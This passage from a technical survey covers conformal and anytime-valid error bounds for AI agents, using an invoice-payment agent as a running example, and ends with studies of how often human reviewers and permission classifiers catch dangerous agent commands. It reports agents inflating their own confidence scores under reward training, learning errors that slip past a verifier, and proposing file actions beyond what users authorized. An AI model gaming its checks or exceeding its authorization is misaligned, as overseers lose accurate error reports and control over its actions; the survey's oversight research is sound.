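
where b is the promised action rate, s is the slack, and k is how far above the limit the error rate is for the last cases the agent could afford to accept. The labelled cases establish the error rate and the unlabelled ones establish the action rate. Halving the slack roughly quadruples both numbers. In simulations designed to match the theory, the number of labelled cases grew as the slack to the power −2.0. In two other sets of simulations the power was −1.6 and −1.8.

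These rates assume that the operator knows the weights. Liu and colleagues prove that an operator who knows only an upper limit on the weights, of 2 or more, may be unable to certify anything, however much data they collect. Their proof uses a minimum action rate of 50% and an error limit of 50%. In an example with invoices, 25% have an error rate just under the error limit, 44% have one above it, and the other 31% fall into a huge number of tiny groups, arranged in pairs. The agent is slightly safer on one group in each pair, and the shift has tripled one group's frequency relative to the other's. The group that became more common is the riskier one in every pair in world A and the safer one in world B.

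To tell the two worlds apart, the operator needs labelled old cases and unlabelled new cases from the same pair. However much data the operator has, there could be so many pairs that almost none contains both. In world A, the agent can't keep both promises at any threshold, so a valid procedure must almost always refuse. It must then also refuse at least half the time in world B, where the agent could have acted on up to 75% of cases.

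Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a simpler shift. They divide the inputs into a few groups in advance and assume that all cases in a group have the same weight, which the operator can estimate by counting. The supplier example fits this assumption if the mix of invoices within each supplier group stays the same. If the assumption is wrong, the certificate can be wrong too. In their simulations where the weights varied within groups, the procedure issued false certificates without any sign of trouble.

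They also compared several methods on 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs in each:

| Method | Settings with a certificate | False certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | None |
| Weights estimated by group | 8 | None |
| Worst case over all allowed weights | 0 | None |
| Estimates treated as exact | 1,024 | Significantly too many in 662 settings |

Estimating the weights made certification very rare. In one setting, the method with known weights needed 16,384 cases to certify every time, while the method with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. Other differences between the methods account for some of this 64-fold gap. Certification also became much rarer as the number of groups grew. With about a million cases, the method with estimated weights always certified with 4 groups, certified 72% of the time with 8, and never certified with 16 or more.

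Liu and colleagues calibrated on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and deployed on NewsQA, which has questions about news stories. They required an action rate of at least 60% with at most 10% errors. The procedure refused certification in all 2,000 runs, half with Llama-3-8B and half with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Because it rarely certifies anything, the refusals alone are weak evidence that the requirements couldn't be met. But the labels for the news questions, which the procedure hadn't used, indicate that the refusals were correct. At 10% errors, Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. Treating the estimates as exact would have approved Llama in 99.9% of runs, with an error rate of 28%. More data wouldn't have helped, so the operator needed a better model, a lower required action rate or a higher error limit.

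### Repairing a shift and noticing one

Priye and colleagues tested repairs for label and concept shifts on models that sort requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants. Their certificates allowed an error rate of at most 10%. For the label shift, they raised the share of requests that fit none of the known categories to 30%, and the selective error rate at the old threshold was 24.7%.

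| Repair after the label shift | Selective error rate | Action rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 6.5% | 45.5% |
| Estimated weights | 13.3% | 68.7% |

Exact weights brought the error rate back under 10%, but the models handled fewer than half the requests. With estimated weights, the models acted more often but missed the error-rate target.

For the concept shift, Priye and colleagues turned some of the models' confident right answers into errors and left the requests unchanged. Because the inputs stay the same, every weight based on them is 1 and weighting has no effect. After a 5% shift, recalibrating on fresh post-shift labels lowered the error rate to 8.7% but roughly halved the action rate, to 51.7%. After a 10% shift, no run could certify any threshold. The models' confidence no longer ranked right answers above wrong ones well enough, and recalibration can't fix that ranking.

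Recalibration also has to start in time. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and tested for a change at 40 checkpoints. It detected a concept shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

Small shifts take a long time to detect because errors are rare. Suppose the invoice agent's selective error rate rises from 1.5% to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a single test at the 5% level, the operator needs to check roughly 1,200 payments. If they check one payment in twenty, the agent will have made 24,000 payments by then, with about 240 more errors than at the old rate.

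### Agents that read other agents' messages

An agent's score can change even when the task and the right answer don't. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open-weight language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone, with a target of 90% set coverage. They then showed the models the same questions along with messages from other agents that all gave the same wrong answer. Average set coverage fell to 74%, though it rose above 90% when the other agents were right.

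Weighting by question can't fix this, because the questions are the same, so all the weights are 1. The operator could count the messages as part of the input, which would make this a covariate shift. But the weighting would then require knowing how common each kind of message will be, and whoever controls the other agents can change their messages at any time.

With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma-9B kept its 90% set coverage while Qwen-7B fell to 61%. The two models' confidence when answering alone was nearly the same, so it didn't predict this difference.

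Recalibrating on answers given under the same influence restored average set coverage to 90%. After recalibration, however, a system that averaged the four models' probabilities and acted only when its set held one answer acted on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when the models answered alone. An operator whose agent reads other agents' messages should at least include such messages in the calibration data, and a person should approve any action with serious consequences.

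### What each guarantee requires after a shift

| Guarantee | Kind of shift | What survives | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bound over all cases | Any | No stated bound | Future cases like the calibration cases |
| Separate bound for each group | Covariate, if only group sizes change | The bound for each group | Groups fixed in advance, with the same mix of cases inside each |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Covariate | Joint error rate, in expectation | Accurate weights, and calibration data for every kind of future case |
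| The same, weighted by right answer | Label | Joint error rate, in expectation | The new frequency of each right answer |
| Binomial test on a resampled calibration set | Covariate | Selective error rate, with probability 1 − delta | Known weights of at most B, and about B times as much data |
| Target divided by B | Any in which no combination of input and right answer becomes more than B times as common | Joint error rate | A limit B that the operator can defend |
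| More weight on recent cases | Gradual drift of any kind | Set coverage, minus a stated loss | An assumed limit on the drift |
| Certificate with a minimum action rate | Covariate | Selective error rate and action rate, with probability 1 − delta | Known weights, or equal weights within a few groups |
| Recalibration on new labels | Any that has run its course | The original guarantee | Enough labelled cases from after the shift |

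## Keeping the bound while the agent acts, learns and is updated

A new branch or approval rule changes an agent's cases regardless of what the agent does. The agent's own actions can also cause a shift, and so can retraining by its developers. Recalibrating may not be enough, because the recalibrated agent behaves differently and can cause another shift.

### How an agent undoes its own calibration

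An agent's actions can change the cases it receives later. Suppose the invoice agent pays nearly every bill under $500 without a purchase order. Some suppliers notice and start splitting large bills into small ones. The split bills get the same high scores as ordinary small bills, but paying them is more often a mistake, so the selective error rate rises even though the threshold hasn't changed.

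Updating the model changes what a score means. Suppose a new version gets 500 of 10,000 proposals wrong, down from 705, but is also more confident. It pays 9,500 invoices on its own, 300 of them wrongly, so the selective error rate rises from 1.5% to 3.2% even though the model makes fewer errors overall. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) points out that an update changes the scores and the chance of error at the same time, so a test of the old version's scores doesn't apply to the new one.

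Training can also inflate the scores directly. An agent rewarded for every invoice it finishes alone can earn more by raising its scores without changing a single proposal. In the worst case, all 10,000 invoices pass the threshold and 7.05% of the payments are wrong. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts a conformal threshold while training the agent's score. On two question-answering benchmarks, it cut costs by up to 30% compared with other methods, with no loss of reliability. Adjusting the threshold can cancel out a general rise in scores, but it can't separate wrong proposals from right ones if training has made them score equally high.

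Recalibration can make an agent less safe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that has to keep a quantity x above zero. Its model of the machine assumes that a positive command raises x, but it actually lowers x. The calibration runs use only a constant negative command, so x rises and every run is safe. Conformal prediction then turns the model's errors in those runs into a safety margin. The new controller applies the margin by giving a large positive command whenever x is close to zero, which pushes x below zero, and a larger margin makes the command larger.

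Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this by changing the controller in limited steps. After each step, they collect new runs under the current controller and widen the margin enough to cover the largest increase in model error that the next step could cause.

### Feedback covariate shift

Feedback covariate shift is a covariate shift in which the new distribution depends on data already observed. Fannjiang and colleagues formalized it in 2022 for biomolecular design, where a model trained on past experiments chooses the next molecules to test. For the invoice agent, the input is an invoice and a proposed action. The chance that a given action on a given invoice is wrong stays the same, but the agent starts to propose different actions as it learns from its log.

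Under feedback covariate shift, the calibration data help determine the new mix of cases, so past and future cases depend on each other. Weighting each case by how much more common it has become doesn't account for that dependence. This problem didn't arise when the company opened its branch abroad, because the calibration data had no effect on the new mix of suppliers.

### Conformal Policy Control

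When the agent causes the shift, the operator has one advantage, because the agent's developers can calculate how likely the new agent is to take a new action, even though nobody knows how the world will respond to it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The operator starts with a safe policy, such as last month's agent, whose expected loss is known to be at most alpha. Training then produces an optimized policy whose safety is unknown.

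The method limits how far the deployed policy can move from the safe one. It caps each action's probability at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

new probability ∝ min(optimized probability, β × safe probability).

Suppose that for every invoice, the safe policy pays with probability 20% and asks for a purchase order with probability 80%. The optimized policy pays with probability 90%. In 1,000 past cases, the safe policy paid 200 invoices, 3 of them wrongly, and asking never counts as an error. To bound the loss under a new policy, the operator can use the weighted version of conformal risk control again. Each past case's weight is now the new probability of its action divided by the old one, and the largest weight stands in for that of the next case. These are the bounds for four values of β:

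| β | Pays | Asks | Weight of a past payment | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 20% | 80% | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 1.6% |
| 4.5 | 90% | 10% | 4.5 | 1.8% |

The search starts at the smallest β, which reproduces the safe policy, and stops before the first value whose bound exceeds the target. With a 1% target, it would choose β = 0.5 from these four values. The loss here is the joint error rate. The selective error rate would still be around 1.5%, because in this example the cap changes how often the agent pays but not the mix of invoices it pays.

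When each action is a whole text, there are too many possible actions to rescale every probability, so Prinster and colleagues use rejection sampling. The software draws an action from the optimized policy and keeps it with probability β × safe probability / optimized probability, or always if that value is above 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With a β of 0.5, it keeps 11% of the draws in which the agent would pay and all of those in which it would ask, so each decision takes five draws on average. A similar procedure that draws from the safe policy would take 2.5.

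The theorem bounds the expected loss by

alpha + max(alpha, B − alpha) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε limits the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. With a 1% target and a B of 1, an ε of only 1% nearly doubles the bound, to 1.99%.

The theorem also requires the exact weights, which account for every order in which the policies could have produced the data. Twenty cases have 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so the practical algorithm uses estimates that the theorem doesn't cover. The operator needs the probability of each action under both policies, which many commercial models don't provide. The safe policy must have some chance of taking any action that the new one can take. The invoices must keep coming from the same distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds if suppliers respond to the new policy by splitting their bills.

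Prinster and colleagues tested the method on three datasets where a learner chose its own training examples and at most 20% of its choices were allowed to break a constraint. The method kept violations at the limit while the learner's prediction error fell. In a synthetic version of molecule design, over 80% of a small language model's proposals soon became infeasible without control. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer tests. Those limits are far above the 1% an operator might want for payments, and the experiments don't show how much an agent could improve under a limit that strict.

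### From expected loss to high probability

Because Prinster and colleagues bound only the expected loss, an unlucky calibration sample can still lead to a policy that is too risky. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) address this in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. They estimate the loss of each policy in a finite list, then add a margin meant to cover the largest underestimate among them. Suppose three candidates have estimated losses of 0.5%, 0.7% and 0.9%, and the margin is 0.2 percentage points. With a 1% target, the first two pass and the operator can deploy either. If none passes, the operator falls back on the safe policy.

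To find the margin, Guo and colleagues multiply each past case's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a normal distribution. They add up the results for each candidate, record the largest total, and repeat this many times. They set the margin so that only a fraction delta of these largest totals exceed it. An ordinary bootstrap, which redraws past cases at random, would ignore the order in which the agent collected its data.

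The guarantee is asymptotic. As the number of rounds grows, the chance that the deployed policy's loss exceeds alpha in any one round falls to delta or less, but the theorem doesn't bound that chance after any particular number of rounds. The guarantee also applies to each round separately, so with a delta of 10%, the loss of an agent updated weekly could exceed alpha in about five weeks of the year.

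Guo and colleagues also replace the intractable weights with an approximation that is quick to compute. In tests on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and safety questions, their high-probability method had the lowest loss of the methods compared. Only the diagnosis and stock tasks involved feedback covariate shift. The safety test used a series of language-model versions fixed in advance, and a further test on medical answers involved no updates. The approach therefore still lacks a test on a language model that learns from its own deployment.

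### Correcting the level after every miss

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) needs no assumption about why the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error level of a conformal prediction set after every case:

next level = current level + γ × (alpha − miss).

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower level gives a larger set, so an agent that acts only on single-answer sets becomes more cautious after a miss.

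With a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to −0.035. When the level is below zero, the set contains every possible answer, so the agent has to defer the next seven cases while the level climbs back to zero.

This mechanism also proves the long-run bound. A set with every answer can't miss, so the level never falls below −γ. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level never rises above 1 + γ. Every surplus miss moves the level down by γ, and the limited range of the level therefore limits the surplus. After T cases,

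|average miss rate − alpha| ≤ (max(first level, 1 − first level) + γ) / (T × γ).

The bound holds for any sequence of cases, including one chosen by an adversary who watches the agent. With a step size of 0.05, a first level of 0.1 and 1,000 cases, it is

(0.9 + 0.05) / (1,000 × 0.05) = 0.019.

After 1,000 cases, the average can still be 1.9 percentage points off target. The proof gives a tighter limit on excess misses, which are what matter for safety. It allows between 81 and 103 misses, or 8.1% to 10.3%. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the two-sided bound is 18.1 points, and there can be up to 121 misses. They tested the method on forecasts of stock volatility, where the coverage of its prediction sets over two-year windows stayed close to 90%. A fixed level failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

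A rule that ignores the data can satisfy the same kind of guarantee. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes one as a baseline. For a 10% target, the rule returns a set containing every possible answer nine times, then an empty set once, and repeats, so it misses exactly 10% of the time. Similarly, an agent that paid every tenth invoice without reading it would keep its joint error rate within 10%.

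A long-run average also gives little protection against an early cluster of irreversible errors. With a step size of 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, ACI can miss 23 times in a row before the level falls below zero. If the agent acted on all 23 and paid a fraudster each time, a long run of correct payments afterwards would lower the average error rate but wouldn't recover the money. If a run of hits has first raised the level to 0.5, ACI can miss 112 times in a row.

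Larger steps cut such runs short, but they make the agent erratic. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) study this in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. Even with a perfect fixed threshold, the number of misses varies by chance. If the true miss rate is 10%, the number of misses in 1,000 cases has a standard deviation of about 9.5. ACI with a step size of 0.05 allows only three more misses than the expected 100, so it has to tighten the threshold after chance produces too many misses and loosen it after chance produces too few, although nothing about the cases has changed.

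Gui and colleagues consider rules that must keep the average within a constant times T^(−β) of the target, where β is now an exponent. They prove that if β is at most 1/2, a rule can meet this limit on every sequence and still do about as well as split conformal prediction when the cases are independent draws from one distribution. If β is above 1/2, the rule's total disagreement with an ideal rule must grow at least as fast as T^β. ACI with fixed steps has a β of 1, so its average disagreement per case does not fall to zero as T grows.

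*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that the usual guarantee for the next case is impossible when the sequence of cases can be anything, so researchers settle for bounding the average error rate. An operator who needs more than an average has to assume something about the sequence.

### A bound that holds at every moment

An anytime-valid guarantee is a bound that holds, with a stated probability, simultaneously at every moment of a deployment. The ordinary binomial test doesn't give one, because an operator who repeats it after every payment until it passes gets many chances to certify a bad threshold.

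Khosravi and Huo's Conformal Selective Acting (CSA) gives an anytime-valid bound on the selective error rate. Their motivating example is a hospital that updates a clinical assistant every week and has promised that at most 5% of the assistant's released answers will fail a set of rule-based checks. These checks serve as the verifier, marking each answer right or wrong.

CSA keeps a running statistic for each of several thresholds fixed in advance. The statistic resembles the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the threshold is safe. After each case that scores at or above the threshold, the software multiplies it by

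1 + λ × alpha if the answer was right, or 1 − λ × (1 − alpha) if it was wrong.

The operator must set the bet λ before the verdict arrives. Cases below the threshold leave the statistic unchanged. If the true error rate at the threshold is alpha or more, no choice of bets makes the statistic grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/delta is then at most delta. The operator can therefore check the statistic after every case and certify the threshold as soon as it reaches 1/delta.

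With a 5% target and a bet of 0.5, a right answer multiplies the statistic by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525, so one error cancels about 26 right answers. For a single threshold and a delta of 5%, the statistic has to reach 20, which takes 122 right answers in a row. A binomial test run once, at a time fixed in advance, would need 59 in a row. If 15 thresholds share the same delta, each statistic has to reach 300, which takes 231 in a row.

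The size of the bet strongly affects how many cases a strict target requires. At the largest valid bet, 1/(1 − alpha), an error-free record passes after exactly as many cases as in the binomial test, but a single error sets the statistic to zero permanently. CSA instead adjusts its bets to the average result so far, and these bets are very small when alpha is small. By its formula, with 15 thresholds and no errors, a 5% target takes about 2,060 cases and a 1% target about 56,000. With the largest valid bet, the 1% target would take 568 error-free cases. An operator with a strict target should therefore use a betting rule other than CSA's, which Ville's inequality allows.

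The agent uses the loosest certified threshold and defers everything if there is none. With probability at least 1 − 2 × delta, the following bound then holds after every number of actions N at once:

selective error rate ≤ alpha + drift allowance + c₁ × √(L/N) + c₂ × L/N,

where L = ln(1/delta) + ln ln(eN + e).

The drift allowance covers however much the operator has declared in advance that the agent may get worse. The last two terms add slack for bad luck. The theorem doesn't give values for c₁ and c₂, so an operator can't calculate the bound from it directly. If c₁ were 1 and delta 5%, the first slack term alone would be 22 percentage points after 100 actions, 2.3 points after 10,000 and 0.24 points after a million.

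The formula would therefore allow many errors at the start. Early protection comes from the certificate, because the agent doesn't act until there is strong evidence that the threshold is safe. If the threshold is safe, an early cluster of errors can only be due to chance.

For that to hold, the model and its scores must be fixed before each verdict, and loosening the threshold must never lower the error rate. A certified threshold must also stay safe, which is the hardest condition for an agent that keeps learning. If an update makes the agent worse, the agent can still be acting on an old certificate. Khosravi and Huo offer a version that cancels every certificate at regular intervals, and it then takes roughly 100 to 400 cases to certify the agent again. Even this version tolerates only limited worsening within each interval.

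*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) derives an anytime-valid bound on the selective error rate in another way, by dividing an upper bound on the joint error rate by a lower bound on the action rate. If the joint error rate is at most 1.3% and the action rate is at least 65%, the selective error rate is at most 2%.

### How CSA did in tests

Khosravi and Huo ran CSA ten times on each combination of eight question sets and six error targets, and found no violations in the 480 runs. Conformal risk control had no violations either, but it refused to act in 26 of the 48 combinations, compared with 15 for CSA. On school mathematics problems with a 5% target, CSA acted on 71.7% of the questions and got 2.6% of those wrong.

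These runs can't show whether CSA prevents early clusters of errors, because the count of violations began only after 500 actions. Each run also repeated the same questions 30 times in shuffled order.

In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned the models as they went, after every 100 questions, on answers that the verifier had accepted. ACI and Learn then Test, the fixed-threshold procedure from earlier, served as comparisons:

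| Question set | Target | CSA: action rate | CSA: error rate | Learn then Test: action rate | ACI: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 40% | 53.3% | 32.2% | 6.2% | 44.0% |
| MedQA | 25% | 52.0% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 26.0% |
| HEAD-QA | 30% | 90.9% | 27.2% | 37.8% | 28.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 15% | 64.7% | 10.1% | 62.0% | 15.6% |
| CaseHOLD | 35% | 59.7% | 28.5% | 26.4% | 36.1% |

All the error rates are selective. CSA met every target and acted more often than Learn then Test, but the targets are far looser than an operator would accept for payments. The models produced 10,300 answers in total, and the researchers made each stream five times longer by shuffling it, which mixes answers from before and after the updates.

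The MATH results also raise doubts about the count of violations. In at least one run, CSA's running error rate reached 57.7% after the first 500 actions, against a target of 40%. Khosravi and Huo count no violation because they allow for the slack in the theorem. Yet the same table lists violations in 12 of 20 runs for a fixed threshold whose running error rate never exceeded 44.4%, which is hard to explain if both methods had the same limit. The stability condition also didn't hold exactly, since the loosest safe threshold, as estimated from the data, became stricter after three of the seven updates.

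CSA had no violations in 160 runs on questions arranged in 16 deliberately difficult orders, but it never acted in nine of those orders.

### What the verifier checks, and when it runs

CSA's guarantee covers only errors that the verifier can detect. Suppose a verifier compares the supplier, amount and account number on each invoice with the company's records, but doesn't check whether the goods arrived. If 1% of payments fail the check and another 2% are for goods that never came, a certified error bound of 1.5% holds even though 3% of the payments are wrong.

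Training can widen this gap. Khosravi and Huo's agents learn from the same verifier that certifies them, so training doesn't discourage errors that the verifier misses. If an agent finds a kind of wrong answer that passes, it can produce more of those answers while its certified error rate falls. Khosravi and Huo tested a verifier that randomly reversed up to 20% of its verdicts, and CSA's action rate fell from 59.8% to 35.0%. But random mistakes make a good agent look worse, so this test doesn't cover a verifier that consistently passes the same kind of error. To measure such errors, the operator needs an independent audit of payments that passed.

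An operator with a verifier may not need a threshold. In the hospital example, the assistant could run the dosage and guideline checks before it releases an answer and withhold every answer that fails. No released answer would then fail the checks, and the hospital would need no statistics to ensure this. CSA's algorithm runs the verifier on every case, including deferred ones, but only after deciding whether to release the answer. In one test, writing an answer took 17 seconds and checking it took 59 microseconds, so checking before release would add almost no delay.

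The difference can be large. On MedQA with a 20% error target, CSA released 39.4% of the answers, and 11.4% of those were wrong. A verifier that checked answers before release would have released only the correct ones, which were 68.5% of the total. That verifier was the benchmark's answer key, which no deployed agent has. But whenever a check can run before the action, the operator should use it to block failures. A statistical guarantee is useful for errors that are only discovered afterwards, such as when a supplier complains that a payment never arrived.

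### Labels that arrive late or not at all

Errors discovered afterwards bring their own difficulty, because the operator gets some labels late and others never. The methods differ in how much feedback they need:

| Method | What it bounds | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Policy Control | Expected loss per case | The result of each action taken, and its probability under each policy |
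| Guo and colleagues' extension | Loss in each round, with a probability that approaches 1 − delta or more | The same |
| ACI | Average miss rate over a long run | For every case, whether the set held the right answer |
| CSA | Selective error rate at every moment | A verdict on every proposal, including deferred ones |

Suppose the agent pays 1,000 invoices a week and complaints take six weeks to arrive. If an update raises the selective error rate to 5%, the agent will make about 300 wrong payments before the first complaint arrives. No method can adjust for errors that nobody has reported yet, so the operator should limit how much the agent can pay in the meantime.

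Late labels also make ACI overshoot. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains that the rule can issue several predictions before the effect of its last correction is known. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves a guarantee for a related method with labels up to D rounds late, but part of the allowed error grows D times as large. With a step size of 0.05 and a 10% target, a constant of 0.045 becomes 0.9 when labels can be 20 rounds late. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) instead describes running several copies of the method in turn, so that each copy gets its label before its next case. With a delay of 30 rounds, each of the 30 copies learns from only a thirtieth of the data.

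Anytime-valid bounds can still hold when labels arrive late, if the delay is independent of the outcome. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves this for a betting statistic that processes labels in the order they arrive, with each bet fixed before its batch comes in. The proof doesn't cover a system that changes its state in response to the labels. Payments also often violate the delay condition, because a wrong payment leads to a complaint weeks later, while a right one usually leads to no message. If the operator counts every payment without a complaint as right, the latest payments will always look safer than they are.

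In some settings, only the actions the agent took have labels. Conformal Policy Control can work with such labels because it reweights the results of past actions. CSA stays valid here, but it can't gather evidence about thresholds looser than the current one, so the agent can never act more often than it does now. If no threshold has a certificate, the agent takes no actions, so it gets no labels and can never start. Khosravi and Huo avoid this by starting from labelled calibration data.

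An invoice system with human reviewers has the opposite gap in its labels. The reviewers label the deferred invoices as they handle them, but nobody checks the payments the agent made alone, which determine the selective error rate. A random audit can supply the missing labels. Khosravi and Huo analyze a version of CSA that checks each case with a set probability and gives each verdict more weight to make up for the unchecked cases.

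The method was tested on mathematics problems with a target error rate of 40%. The first certificate came after an average of 70 cases when every case was checked, and after 705 when 10% were checked. The average final error rate met the target in both settings, but the number of runs with a violation at some point rose from 1 in 20 to 6 in 20. With so few runs, that increase could be due to chance, but an operator who audits only a tenth of the cases can expect to wait about ten times as long for a certificate.

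## Counting the errors on actions sent to a human

The bounds so far count a deferred action as harmless. But a reviewer can approve a wrong payment, and the money is then lost just as if the agent had acted alone. The error rate of the whole system therefore has two parts:

whole-system error rate = action rate × selective error rate + deferral rate × error rate after review.

The first part is the joint error rate, which a threshold can bound. The second depends on the reviewer. In the main example, the agent deferred 3,000 invoices and was wrong about 600 of them. Here is the total for reviewers who catch different shares of those 600:

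| Share caught | Errors the reviewer lets through | Errors the agent makes alone | Whole-system error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 105 | 1.05% |
| 90% | 60 | 105 | 1.65% |
| 50% | 300 | 105 | 4.05% |
| 13.6% | 518 | 105 | 6.23% |

The reviewer would have to catch 92.5% of the wrong proposals to keep the whole system's error rate at 1.5%. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of them lets through almost five times as many errors as the agent makes when it acts alone, so a stricter limit on the agent's own errors would hardly change the total.

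The operator can't tell a good reviewer from a bad one by their approval rate. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the 600 wrong proposals and accepts every right one approves 97% of the invoices, but so does a perfect reviewer whose agent is wrong 3% of the time.

Chatrath and colleagues use the same sum for their audits of patient records. They had no clinician's verdicts on the deferred audits, so they assumed that reviewers would get 90% of those audits right. Under that assumption, no threshold could raise the whole system's accuracy above 90%, because the agents were less accurate than that on the audits they handled alone. They also calculated that, for the system to qualify at 76% reliability, reviewers would need to be 67.7% accurate with Sonnet 5 and 80.5% accurate with GPT-5.4. Deferred cases may be harder than average, so a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor substitute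 for accuracy measured on deferred ones.

### How much reviewers catch

The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before running most commands, and users approved 97% of these prompts. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, checks each command and decides whether to allow or block it.

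To compare human reviewers with a classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers stopped it 143 times (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

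The classifier and people also missed many of the same commands. People stopped only six of the 116 that the classifier would have allowed. If every command had needed both approvals, the share caught would have risen from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

The setting was artificial. Testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Each saw a single planted command. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

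Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

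People do push back in other situations. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of them probably wanted something different, so 39% isn't the share of bad plans they caught. But it suggests that people pay more attention to one readable plan than to the fiftieth command they are asked to approve.

Careful checking takes time as well as attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced code that passed the visible checks but had a hidden defect. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an operator can't find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

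Seeing the agent fail made the programmers more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

How an agent presents its work also affects whether people catch its errors. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who read a long list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reports of file damage and similar incidents. In 80 of them, users had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

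### Why a catch rate is not an error bound

A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous actions doesn't limit errors to 11% of actions, or to any other figure. The result depends on the base rate, which is how often the agent proposes something dangerous. If b is the base rate and m is the share of dangerous actions missed, and the check never blocks a harmless action, then

dangerous share of permitted actions = b × m / (b × m + 1 − b).

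| Base rate | Missed by the check | Dangerous share of permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% (classifier) | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86.4% (testers) | 0.09% |
| 1 in 20 | 11% (classifier) | 0.6% |
| 1 in 20 | 86.4% (testers) | 4.3% |

The testers would let through a smaller share with the safer agent than the classifier would with the riskier one. To bound the error rate, the operator needs an upper limit on the base rate of dangerous proposals as well as a catch rate. If at most 1 in 200 proposals is dangerous and the check misses at most 15% of those, then at most 0.075% of all proposals are dangerous ones that get through.

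If blocked actions go to a person for review, the base rate also affects how many of them are false alarms. An earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If 1 in 1,000 proposed actions were harmful, that rate and an 89% catch rate would produce 89 correct blocks and about 400 false alarms per 100,000 proposals. About four in five of the blocked actions would be harmless, and the reviewer might start approving by habit again.

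The catch rate varies with the cases tested. That earlier version missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With only 52 real actions, the 95% upper bound on that miss rate is about 28%.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher miss rates on a different test. Yang and colleagues ran three coding agents on tasks such as deleting old files, where the user's request often left out whose files the agent could delete. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorized. Codex's checker approved 93% of such actions, and Qwen Code's approved 80%. When they submitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's checker two more times, it approved 10 and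 then 16.

Most of these actions broke rules that the checkers could not have known. Once the request stated the rules, the three checkers missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions. In 384 new runs with the rules stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions, so clearer instructions reduced both how often agents proposed such actions and how often checkers missed them.

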